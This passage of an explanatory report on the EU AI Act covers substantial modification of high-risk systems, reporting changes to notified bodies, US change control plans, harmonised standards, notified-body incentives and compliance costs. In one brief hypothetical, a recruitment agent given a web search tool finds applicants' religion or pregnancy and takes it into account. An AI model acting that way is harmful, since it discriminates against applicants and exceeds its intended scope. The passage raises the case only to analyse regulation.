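The word "affects" is also ambiguous, since a change that makes a system more accurate affects its compliance too. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) compares the definition with the test in the Commission's Blue Guide, which is whether a change has created a different hazard or raised the level of risk. A pure improvement would not count under that test. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, but Schnurr mainly calls for a clearer one.

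The European Commission must provide that clarity in guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Article 96* (2026), its online copy of the amended text. It had apparently not published them by early December 2026. The draft guidelines it issued in May are about which systems are high-risk. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines on substantial modification should list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing guidance on medical software does.

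### What the provider must tell the notified body

Annex VII has separate rules for changes to the company's procedures and changes to the AI system.

As described in the section on audits, point 3.4 requires the provider to announce any intended change, however small, to the quality management system or to the list of AI systems under it. For example, the provider must announce a decision to retrain the stadium model weekly instead of monthly.

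Under point 4.7, the provider must tell the notified body that issued the certificate about any change that could affect the AI system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change is a substantial modification. If it is, the system needs a new conformity assessment. If not, the notified body can assess only the change and, if it approves, issue a supplement to the certificate. Other changes require neither a new assessment nor a supplement, and the provider does not have to report them under this point.

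The provider must report any change that *could* affect compliance, so the threshold for reporting a change is lower than the threshold for a new assessment. Point 4.7 of the AI Act's Annex VII makes no exception for planned changes, sets no deadline for the notified body's decision and has no procedure for emergencies. If attackers discover that a printed pattern on a cap fools the stadium system, the provider may need to change the model that night. Article 20 requires providers to correct a non-compliant system immediately, so the provider should probably install the fix and tell the notified body at the same time, but the annex does not confirm this.

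Many providers will never use point 4.7. The provider of a CV tool assesses its own system, so it decides whether a change is substantial and, if so, repeats the internal control procedure. For AI in Section A products, Article 43(3) applies point 3 of Annex VII but not point 4.7. The maker of the chest scan software must therefore follow the rules on reporting changes in medical device law. Article 43(4) still requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, so the two laws could treat the same update differently.

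### Four changes to the stadium system

The table applies these rules to the stadium system, which has a certificate from a notified body.

| Change | Likely result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A bug fix stops the software crashing when a camera disconnects | The provider records the change | Whether the fix also alters the matching |
| The provider retrains the model monthly, within limits set in the original file | No new assessment | Whether the provider must report each version |
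| The provider installs a different face recognition model | A new assessment, or perhaps a supplement | Whether an improvement "affects" compliance |
| The provider sells the system to shops to spot suspected shoplifters | Probably a new assessment | How different the new use has to be |

The provider can check the bug fix by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 photographs. If every match score is identical, the fix probably hasn't changed the matching. If some scores differ, the change could affect accuracy and the provider should report it.

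For the monthly retraining, the original file might allow the provider to release a new version only if it misses fewer than 1% of the people on the watch list. The provider should also compare each version with the one the notified body examined, not just with last month's. If the only limit were that each version could miss at most 0.2 percentage points more than last month's, the miss rate could rise by 2.4 points in a year.

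Monthly testing also gives poor versions more chances to pass. A version that misses 1% of people has a 5% chance of passing the 299-person test described earlier. If all 12 versions in a year were this poor, the chance of at least one passing would be 46%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the provider would have to test each version on 543 people.

Retraining could affect compliance, so point 4.7, read literally, requires the provider to send the notified body 12 reports a year. This would remove much of the benefit of planning the changes. The notified body could instead assess the retraining plan with the original file and make the plan's limits a condition of the certificate. Annex VII allows conditions on a certificate, but does not provide for them to replace the reports.

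A different recognition model makes the old accuracy results almost useless. Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment, but a provider that planned only to "use better models when available" has given the assessor nothing to test. Under the Blue Guide, a maker need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. For example, tests of how the cameras encrypt their images might still be valid.

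Selling the system to shops changes none of its code. But the Act defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so a new brochure could change the intended purpose. Schnurr considers a change substantial if it moves a system from one use listed in Annex III to another, but finds the threshold unclear when a provider extends a system within the same listed use. The sale to shops is an extension of this kind, because stadium security and detecting shoplifting both involve remote biometric identification. A new assessment still seems right, since shops have different lighting and camera angles, and the consequences differ for people the system wrongly identifies. A move from football stadiums to concert halls would be harder to decide.

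### When is a changed system still the same system?

These rules raise the old philosophical question of how much a thing can change before it becomes something else. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, applies a theory of human-made objects to the AI Act. On this account, an AI system remains the same system over time if its function, the commitments that define its proper working, and how well it fulfils them all stay the same. The commitments might concern accuracy, fairness and the ability to explain results.

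Ferrario gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak among older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes. The provider says it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree. On Ferrario's account, the new constraints and explanations changed the commitments, so the clinicians are probably right unless the provider had set out these changes in advance.

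Ferrario's approach is useful because it considers more than accuracy. But if a system must perform exactly as well as before to count as the same system, almost every retrained model would be a new one, so a regulator would have to decide how much change to allow. Ferrario also combines commitments such as accuracy and fairness into one overall level of trustworthiness, so a gain in accuracy could cancel out a loss in fairness. The paper offers a way to analyse disputes about whether a system is new, but not a tested procedure for settling them.

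Ferrario also argues that the Act contains no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. In the paper's second example, a vendor offers two airports face recognition systems that are equally accurate, but charges more for the faster one. The officials buying them have to decide whether they are different products. The same problem would arise if 12 hospitals each adjusted their own copy of the triage software. An assessor who tested one copy could not assume that the results applied to the other 11.

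### Approving changes in advance in the United States

US law on medical devices is more explicit about planned changes. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts, shown here with invented entries for the chest scan software.

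| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the company plans | Retrain the model to read scans from two more makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the company will manage data, retrain, test and release the update | Test 1,000 new scans from each scanner, and release the update only if it meets the limits for missed cancers and false alarms |
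| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Retraining might make the software worse on the old scanners, so the company tests those too |

The FDA expects a plan to cover a limited number of changes that the company can test, and the device must normally keep its intended use. If an update fails the criteria in the protocol, the company cannot release it under the plan. Congress also requires a company that seeks clearance by comparison with an existing device to use the version the FDA originally authorised, not one later changed under a plan.

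The reviewer approves a way of working, as in the abandoned Pre-Cert programme, but only for certain changes to one product. This seems a much safer way to use evidence about an organisation, because every new version must still pass a test that the FDA has seen.

There is less evidence on how the plans work in practice. The FDA accepted an early one in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress had not yet created the specific power to approve such plans. Most authorised AI devices do not have a plan. Companies record the changes they make under a plan but do not need the FDA's approval for each one, so outsiders can't easily count these changes or find out whether they cause more faults than changes the FDA reviews individually.

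The AI Act relies on a similar idea but does not prescribe a protocol or an impact assessment. Under internal control, nobody outside the company has to approve the plan. A provider could still organize the description that Annex IV requires under the three American headings.

### Monitoring after sale

A system can also become less reliable without anyone changing it. If more fans start wearing masks, the stadium system may miss more people than it did in the original tests. This is not a substantial modification, because the system itself has not changed. The certificate for a biometric system can be valid for up to four years, but the problem could develop in weeks.

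Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still complies. The data can come from customers or other sources. An assessor can use the results as evidence about the system, and the provider's response to them as evidence about the organisation.

Some errors are much easier to monitor than others. When the stadium system wrongly matches a fan to the watch list, a guard checks the fan's identity and can record the mistake, but someone on the list whom the system fails to recognise walks in unnoticed. A provider that counts only reported errors could therefore conclude that the system is improving when it has stopped raising alarms.

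The provider could measure the miss rate by adding 20 volunteers to a test list at each match, with different people every time. Suppose the miss rate has risen from 1% to 3%. If the provider investigates after four misses in five matches, it has a 35% chance of noticing the change. If it investigates after ten misses in a season of 25 matches, the chance is about 93%. Under either rule, the risk of a false alarm is about 2% to 3% if the rate has stayed at 1%. Monitoring can therefore catch problems that the first assessment missed, but it may take months, and a provider that retrains monthly will have replaced the model several times by then.

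### Systems already on sale

The grace period for older systems (see the section on procedures) exempts further units of a type and model already on sale, as long as the design does not change significantly.

The July 2026 amendment does not define "type and model" for software. According to the recital, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", but it is a *significant* change that ends it. A bug fix should therefore not end the exemption, but it is uncertain whether monthly retraining changes a system's design or only its parameters. An earlier recital in the Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. This does not fully resolve the uncertainty, because the definition of a substantial modification refers to changes planned in the initial conformity assessment, which many of these older systems will never have had.

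The exemption also gives providers a reason not to change old systems. A company that replaces a biased model with a better one may have to complete its first assessment under the Act, while a competitor that keeps its biased model does not have to. The exemption eventually ends for systems intended for public authorities, but not for those sold to private customers.

### Changes made by other companies

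A CV tool built on another company's language model can change even if the tool's provider does nothing. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. Both versions are long obsolete, but the study showed how much a service can change under the same name.

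If the language model is part of the CV tool, a new version of the model is probably a change to the tool. The tool's provider may not have planned this change, and it could affect the rankings, so it may well be a substantial modification. Article 25 treats a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its new provider. A literal reading could therefore make the language model company responsible for a recruitment tool it does not know exists. Legislators probably did not intend that result, and the Commission's guidelines should confirm it or rule it out.

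The CV tool's provider can reduce the problem by paying for access to a fixed version of the model, though the supplier will eventually withdraw it. The provider can also rank the same 500 CVs every night and investigate if the results differ by more than their usual variation. Article 25 requires a written agreement with the supplier, which can include advance notice of updates. For systems with a certificate, point 4.7 requires the provider to report relevant changes that it becomes aware of as well as those it intends to make, so it must report a relevant update even if another company made it.

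Even an update made under an approved plan can cause problems in another company's system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first provider retrains its model under an approved plan, and the risk scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system was tested with the old scores, so if a patient's score falls, it may now wait too long before alerting a nurse. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, and each could still pass its own provider's tests. The two systems need to be tested together, but the Act does not clearly assign that job to the hospital or to either provider.

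AI agents make such changes more common, because they plan their own steps and use outside tools. Suppose an employer connects a recruitment agent, originally limited to CVs and a calendar, to a web search tool. The agent could now find an applicant's religion or pregnancy on social media and take it into account, even though its underlying model is the same. A search company could also alter the agent's behaviour, to a lesser extent, by changing which results it returns.

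Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in untraceable ways. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory would also give an assessor a practical baseline for later changes. The file could list the tools the agent may use and what it may do with each, and the software could block any others until the provider has tested them. This would block the new search tool until it was tested, but the provider would still need to repeat its tests to cover changes in the tool's results.

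## The standards and assessors the procedures depend on

The AI Act's procedures depend on harmonised standards and on notified bodies competent to assess AI. The stadium company needs at least one of these. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 partly because both were late.

### How a committee writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who draft the standards in working groups. CEN and CENELEC then open each draft to public comment through the national bodies, which later vote on the final text. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of conformity only after this citation.

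The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for standards on ten subjects. Eight correspond to the Act's requirements for AI systems: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are providers' quality management systems and conformity assessment, and technical documentation is not listed separately.

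In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office. They attend meetings and explain the law, but do not draft or vote.

For its final review, the Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

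These criteria suit a standard for ladders better than one for AI, because no single error rate makes sense for both a melanoma detector and a CV-screening tool. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to let providers set the figure themselves. That would be hard to reconcile with the rule against arbitrary choices, unless the standard also specified how providers must justify their figures. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

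### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. They reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed the deadline. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that reflected the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025.

That gave the committee ten weeks. Public consultation on the quality management draft later took twelve weeks by itself, so the second deadline was unrealistic for any standard that had not already been through consultation. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures, including letting a standard skip the final vote if the national bodies had supported the draft during consultation. They aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

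EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard this process is known to have produced so far. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027 and will probably need another extension if the other standards are not ready by then.

The Commission can adopt common specifications as a fallback, but in February it said it had no plans to do so. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that were not good enough, and in the meantime it might publish guidance. Guidance would help the provider of the CV tool but would not let the stadium company avoid a notified body.

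### Does EN 18286 create a presumption?

The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

Under Article 40(1) of the Act, high-risk AI systems that conform to cited standards are presumed to meet the requirements for AI systems in Section 2 of Chapter III. The duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3, which Article 40(1) does not mention. The text therefore does not clearly support the usual view, given in the section on audits, that the citation creates a presumption of conformity with parts of Article 17.

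The wording of Article 40(1) also fits a quality management standard badly. It refers to *systems* that conform to a standard, but EN 18286 applies to the company, so a face recognition system cannot conform to it. Annex VII also omits module H's presumption of conformity for quality systems that follow a harmonised standard.

The Commission's documents are inconsistent on whether the presumption of conformity can cover Article 17. In its 2025 request, the Commission describes the presumption as covering only Articles 9 to 15, but a few paragraphs later it asks for a standard on Article 17. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It rejected the standard for using a different concept of risk and having a different overall aim, not because a presumption was legally impossible.

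The narrow reading fits the words of Article 40(1) better. The Commission clearly intended the broad reading, since citing a harmonised standard normally has little other purpose, but it cannot extend the Act by an implementing decision, so only the Court of Justice or an amendment can settle the matter.

Suppose the stadium company follows EN 18286, but its auditor still thinks the company's procedure for approving new versions is too weak. Under the broad reading, she has to accept the procedure if the standard covers such approvals and the procedure meets it. Under the narrow reading, compliance with the standard is good evidence in the company's favour, but she can ask for more. In practice, most auditors will probably accept compliance, if only to avoid a dispute.

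The Commission also seems to have set aside the checklist criterion against requirements on the company. It is hard to see how it could have applied that criterion strictly to Article 17, since a quality management standard consists almost entirely of such requirements. But as a result, the only finished standard covers the provider's organisation, and a notified body still has no cited standard for judging the AI system itself.

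### Private committees and fundamental rights

The provider of the CV tool chose its own five-point limit on the gap between qualified men and women. A harmonised standard could set that limit at five points, or two, or leave it to the provider. The choice determines how much unequal treatment a lawful product may produce, and it is made by experts appointed by private standards bodies, not by legislators.

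In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC accept that harmonised standards, of which they count more than 3,600 over three decades, have helped to keep dangerous products off the market. But they describe the system as ill-equipped for the risks AI poses to consumers. ANEC nevertheless has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

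Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that a few large companies dominate JTC 21. It asked for public minutes, working documents and a list of the experts' employers and clients. The committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what, or who they work for, without consent. Even the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates to open up the process, has to refer readers to their national standards bodies for details because all ongoing projects are confidential.

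The European Commission (2025) replied to the group in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how, and could only decide whether to endorse the result. This position was awkward given *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, partly because the Commission monitors how the standards bodies write them.

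Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. In its reply the following February, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts, but it still regarded the technical content as a matter for CEN and CENELEC.

The two sides also disagreed about who sits on the committee. The Commission cited a March 2025 survey of JTC 21 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory had found that more than half came from companies and consultancies. Both counts could be roughly right if some of the independents are consultants with corporate clients. Nobody outside the committee can check, because its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

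The Commission's best argument is that drafting these standards takes people who have built AI systems, and most of them work in industry. If JTC 21 had to follow the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, AI providers could not take part. This is a good reason to let them take part, but it does not explain why their affiliations should be secret, since an expert from a large AI company can contribute just as much with the company's name on a public list. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

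In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. By that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 since October, but the public can learn what the experts considered only after they have finished their work.

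In April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable. It reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more.

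The European Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which are not legally binding. Her 27 November announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the request for transparency.

The decision largely clears the Commission's conduct, but an Ombudsman's inquiry cannot establish whether the standards will protect people from discrimination. That depends heavily on the Commission's review of the standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard or cite only part of it, but cannot rewrite it. Because the standards are already more than a year late, the Commission will be under pressure to accept one that is merely adequate. Parliament and member states can object after citation if they notice a problem.

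Money and time also limit who takes part. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, and ETUC €366,000, for all their standards work, not just AI. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, receives €1.65 million and leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

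### How an assessor becomes a notified body

A testing or certification company that wants to assess AI under the Act applies to the notifying authority in its own country. The authority checks the company's independence, competence and procedures, often relying on the national accreditation body, and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it is not. The Commission lists notified bodies in a public database called NANDO.

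The July amendment added Annex XIV, a list of codes for types of AI system, which authorities use to define what each body may assess. This is a sensible precaution because expertise in AI does not transfer easily, and someone who can judge a face recognition test may know very little about lifts. The amendment also lets an assessment body seek designation under both the AI Act and a Section A product law through a single application and assessment. A body that already certifies medical devices should therefore not have to prove the same things twice.

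Bodies designated under Section A laws can assess the AI in products covered by those laws without waiting for an AI Act designation. They must already meet the requirements in four paragraphs of Article 31, which cover independence, conflicts of interest, professional integrity and in-house competence. They must apply for the AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products start, so some may still be waiting for a decision at that point.

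No such interim power exists for biometric systems, because no product law covers them. If the standards are still incomplete in December 2027, the stadium company will need a body designated under the AI Act itself to assess its system, or an authority to do so if the company sells to the police.

Experience with medical devices suggests that a shortage of assessors could delay certification. When the Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 assessors, known as notified bodies, had been designated under it. In 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, partly because there were too few assessors. AI will need fewer assessments at first, since most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act don't require a notified body.

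A certification company also has little reason to hire face recognition specialists early, because it may lose most of its biometric customers once the missing standards are published and providers can assess their own systems. But if companies wait and the standards are late again, there may be nobody to do the assessments. The Commission could reduce this risk by giving assessors a firm timetable for the standards, but it has not been able to get one that is kept.

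### What the assessors have to know

International standards also exist for the assessors. Accreditation bodies use them to decide whether a certification company or laboratory is competent.

| Standard | Who it is for | Evidence they produce |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Mainly about the product |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | About the product |
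| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | About the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 | About the organisation |

A notified body under Annex VII audits the provider's quality management system and assesses the AI system's technical documentation. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone would show that the body can run audits, but not that it can tell whether 299 photographs are enough. ISO/IEC 17065 is closer to the second task, and a certifier that does its own testing must also meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025.

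ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the only one of the four written for AI. It adds requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1. But it covers certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission found unsuitable for Article 17. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 therefore does not show that a body can apply the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 17065 and 17021-1 require someone who did not carry out the assessment to decide on certification. This helps guard against an auditor who has become too friendly with a client, but it does much less about the certification company's interest in keeping that client.

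### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

In ordinary cases the provider chooses its notified body and pays the fee. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have their emissions audited every year by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. Researchers working with the state's pollution regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system for two years. They picked the auditors for these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were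 accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which poor equipment would not easily explain. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most.

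| | Old system in Gujarat | New system | Annex VII of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The provider |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The provider |
| Who repeats the tests | No systematic check | Independent teams, on a random sample | No systematic check |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None |

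On all four points, the Act's normal procedure looks like the old system. The Act's independence rules address other conflicts of interest. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing or selling high-risk AI, and the body may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. The Act also keeps the safeguards against shopping around for a certificate.

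The EU's standard clauses for product laws forbid paying assessors and senior managers according to how many assessments they carry out or what the results are. Article 31 of the AI Act does not repeat this rule, although accreditation standards require certifiers to manage financial pressure on their staff. Even a notified body that did not link pay to results would lose business if it became known as the strictest in Europe.

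Some differences from Gujarat favour the Act. A notified body needs a public designation, which it can lose, and the Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence. A European certification company also has a reputation across many industries to protect. Such a reputation does not guarantee a thorough audit, as TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud in PIP's implants, but nobody has shown that the fee was the reason.

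The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the repeat measurements or the pay. It also depended on a quantity that a second team could measure again with the same kind of instrument, whereas two competent assessors could honestly disagree about whether a CV tool is fair.

Repeat testing would be the easiest of the Gujarat changes to copy. Without changing who pays, an authority could pick one in twenty certified systems at random, run the notified body's tests again on fresh data, and publish how often the results differed. Assigning notified bodies to providers at random would be harder with only a few bodies, especially if just one or two understood a given type of system. The Act already makes exceptions to the provider's free choice of notified body where the AI Office or a market surveillance authority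 takes charge, so legislators evidently did not consider that choice essential.

### The planned European Product Act

The Commission's work programme for 2026 included a European Product Act that would revise the New Legislative Framework. The preparatory work covered digital product passports, rules for refurbished goods, stronger market surveillance and the supervision of notified bodies. Parliament and the Council must agree to the act, so the existing framework will govern the first AI assessments unless the two institutions move unusually fast.

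Orgalim wants self-assessment to remain the default. The consumer groups ANEC and BEUC are more concerned about who writes the rules. They want the EU to amend its standardisation regulation, set out responsibilities more clearly, and rename it the "Standardisation Governance Act".

A change to the standardisation regulation would affect AI sooner than a change to the 2008 framework. The AI Act has its own copy of the framework's clauses on notified bodies, so revising the framework would not by itself change them. Article 40 of the AI Act, however, relies directly on the standardisation regulation. If legislators amended that regulation to require JTC 21 to publish its minutes or its experts' affiliations, the change would apply to work on the AI standards without an amendment to the AI Act.

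## What per-system and per-organisation evidence cost and what each can miss

A notified body charges by the hour, so the price of an assessment depends mainly on how much the body examines. Most published estimates for AI go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered before it proposed the AI Act. The study priced two procedures from medical device law: an examination of a single AI system, and an audit of the maker's quality management system with a review of each product's file. Its figures are dated, since they predate the Act by three years.

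### The 2021 estimates

The single-system estimate was for a product assumed to have cost €170,000 to develop. A notified body would spend 16 hours reading the file, 14 auditing data and records, and 19 testing, at €300 to €400 an hour. With the provider's own paperwork, the total came to €23,000. If the AI was part of a product that already needed an assessment, the extra cost was €16,800, because the maker could use some of the testing and paperwork for both assessments.

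The quality system cost far more. The table gives the estimates for a company of 100 people with one product.

| Cost in euros | New quality system | Upgrade of an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system, including audits | 180,000–292,550 | 104,750–137,300 |
| Preparing and reviewing the first product's file | 13,000–37,500 | 13,000–37,500 |
| Total before the first sale | 193,000–330,050 | 117,750–174,800 |
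| Each year of upkeep | 71,400 | 71,400 |

(The two column headings in the study's table are swapped, but the text below the table has them right.) Most of the yearly figure is the salary of one person to look after the system, which a company with an existing quality system may already be paying.

These estimates rest on few sources. The quality system figures come largely from two interviews with one specialist at Philips, though six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought them the most realistic. Most experts at the workshop thought the study's wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI staff. They also suspected testing would cost more than the study assumed, because no common procedures for testing AI existed. The €23,000 estimate is probably the less reliable one, since 19 hours is very little time to test a face recognition system separately on several groups of people.

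It was also the price of a service that hardly anyone sold. Industry specialists told the researchers that notified bodies did not offer type examination for medical software, because it took too much time and money and they lacked the expertise.

### Newer figures, and how new they are

DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) warns that a small or medium-sized company could face €319,000 in initial costs for one high-risk system. This figure matches the 2021 study's upper estimate for a firm of 50 people and already includes a year of upkeep. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might sidestep the Act, repeats an estimate of up to €400,000, close to the 2021 study's upper first-year figure for a firm of 100. Most of the money in both estimates goes on the quality system, so neither figure is the price of assessing an AI system.

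DIGITALEUROPE also cites a higher figure, €600,000, from a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The figure includes about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10% to 20% of managers' time. DIGITALEUROPE represents companies that would pay these costs, and Kilian heads an AI testing company that could receive some of that money.

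Estimates also differ because people disagree about whether to count the quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the analyst Ben Mueller counted it, while Commission staff left it out because most AI companies already had one. An existing system is not a new cost, but Renda and colleagues estimate that upgrading one costs more than €100,000, so leaving it out entirely understates the cost of the law.

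The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the July 2026 amendment, reuses the original impact assessment and adds a survey. It estimates that, without harmonised standards, costs would be 34% higher, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The 34% looks too low because it seems to count the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. The average among those who gave one would be about 57%. The document also predicts that simpler quality management rules would help about 7,000 more companies, but does not estimate the saving.

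All of these are forecasts, because no provider has to meet the high-risk requirements before December 2027. The amendment may not have changed them much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gained time.

### When a quality system becomes the cheaper route

A simple model shows why companies with many products tend to prefer audits. Suppose a full assessment of one AI system costs *s*. A company can instead spend *F* on a quality system and pay *r* for a lighter check of each AI system. For *n* AI systems, the first route costs *ns* and the second costs *F* + *nr*, so the second is cheaper when *n* is greater than *F*/(*s* − *r*).

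If *F* = €200,000, *s* = €30,000 and *r* = €10,000, the two routes break even at ten systems, where both cost €300,000. A company with 40 systems would save €600,000 by choosing the quality system, but a company with one system would pay seven times as much for it as for the other route.

The 2021 figures are less favourable. Under the quality system route, the notified body charged €3,000 to €7,500 to review a file, compared with €18,200 for a full examination. The saving of €10,700 to €15,200 per system would pay for a new quality system after about 12 to 27 systems. The company would then need a further five to seven new systems every year to cover the upkeep. This calculation assumes that the provider's own paperwork costs the same on both routes, but the study priced it so differently for each that, on its totals, the quality system route can cost more per system than a full examination.

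The model leaves out several things that matter:

- **Updates.** If every version needed a full assessment, a company that released one product monthly would pass the ten-system mark within a year. The AI Act requires a new assessment only for substantial modifications.
- **Delay.** A product that waits for a certificate earns nothing, and Renda and colleagues did not put a price on the wait.
- **The law.** Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality system anyway. *F* is therefore not optional, and a provider saves money from its first system if it can persuade legislators to replace *s* with *r*.
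- **Missed faults.** The lighter check is cheaper partly because the assessor looks at less.

The last omission, the harm from missed faults, can reverse the result. Suppose one system in ten has a serious fault, the lighter check misses half of the faults a full assessment would find, and each missed fault does €200,000 of harm. That adds €10,000 to the real cost of each lighter check and moves the break-even point from ten systems to 20. If each missed fault does €400,000 of harm, the lighter route never becomes cheaper. The provider may not notice this harm, because much of it falls on rejected applicants or misdiagnosed patients.

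### What a sample of files can miss

An audit of a company usually includes reading some of its product files. Suppose two of a company's 20 files are faulty and the notified body reads four at random. The chance that it picks neither faulty file is (16 × 15) / (20 × 19), or 63%. If it reads ten, the chance is still 24%. It would have to read 16 of the 20 to bring the chance below 5%.

The calculation also assumes that an assessor who opens a faulty file recognises the fault. If she does so 70% of the time, the chance of missing both faults in a sample of four rises to 74%. Even reading all 20 files would leave a 9% chance.

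Sampling works much better when the faults have a common cause. If the company trained all 20 products on the same mislabelled scans, any one of the files could reveal the problem. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to look for bad practices that affect many products, but it is likely to miss isolated mistakes. Whether it is good enough depends on which kind of fault is more common in AI companies, and nobody has published a count.

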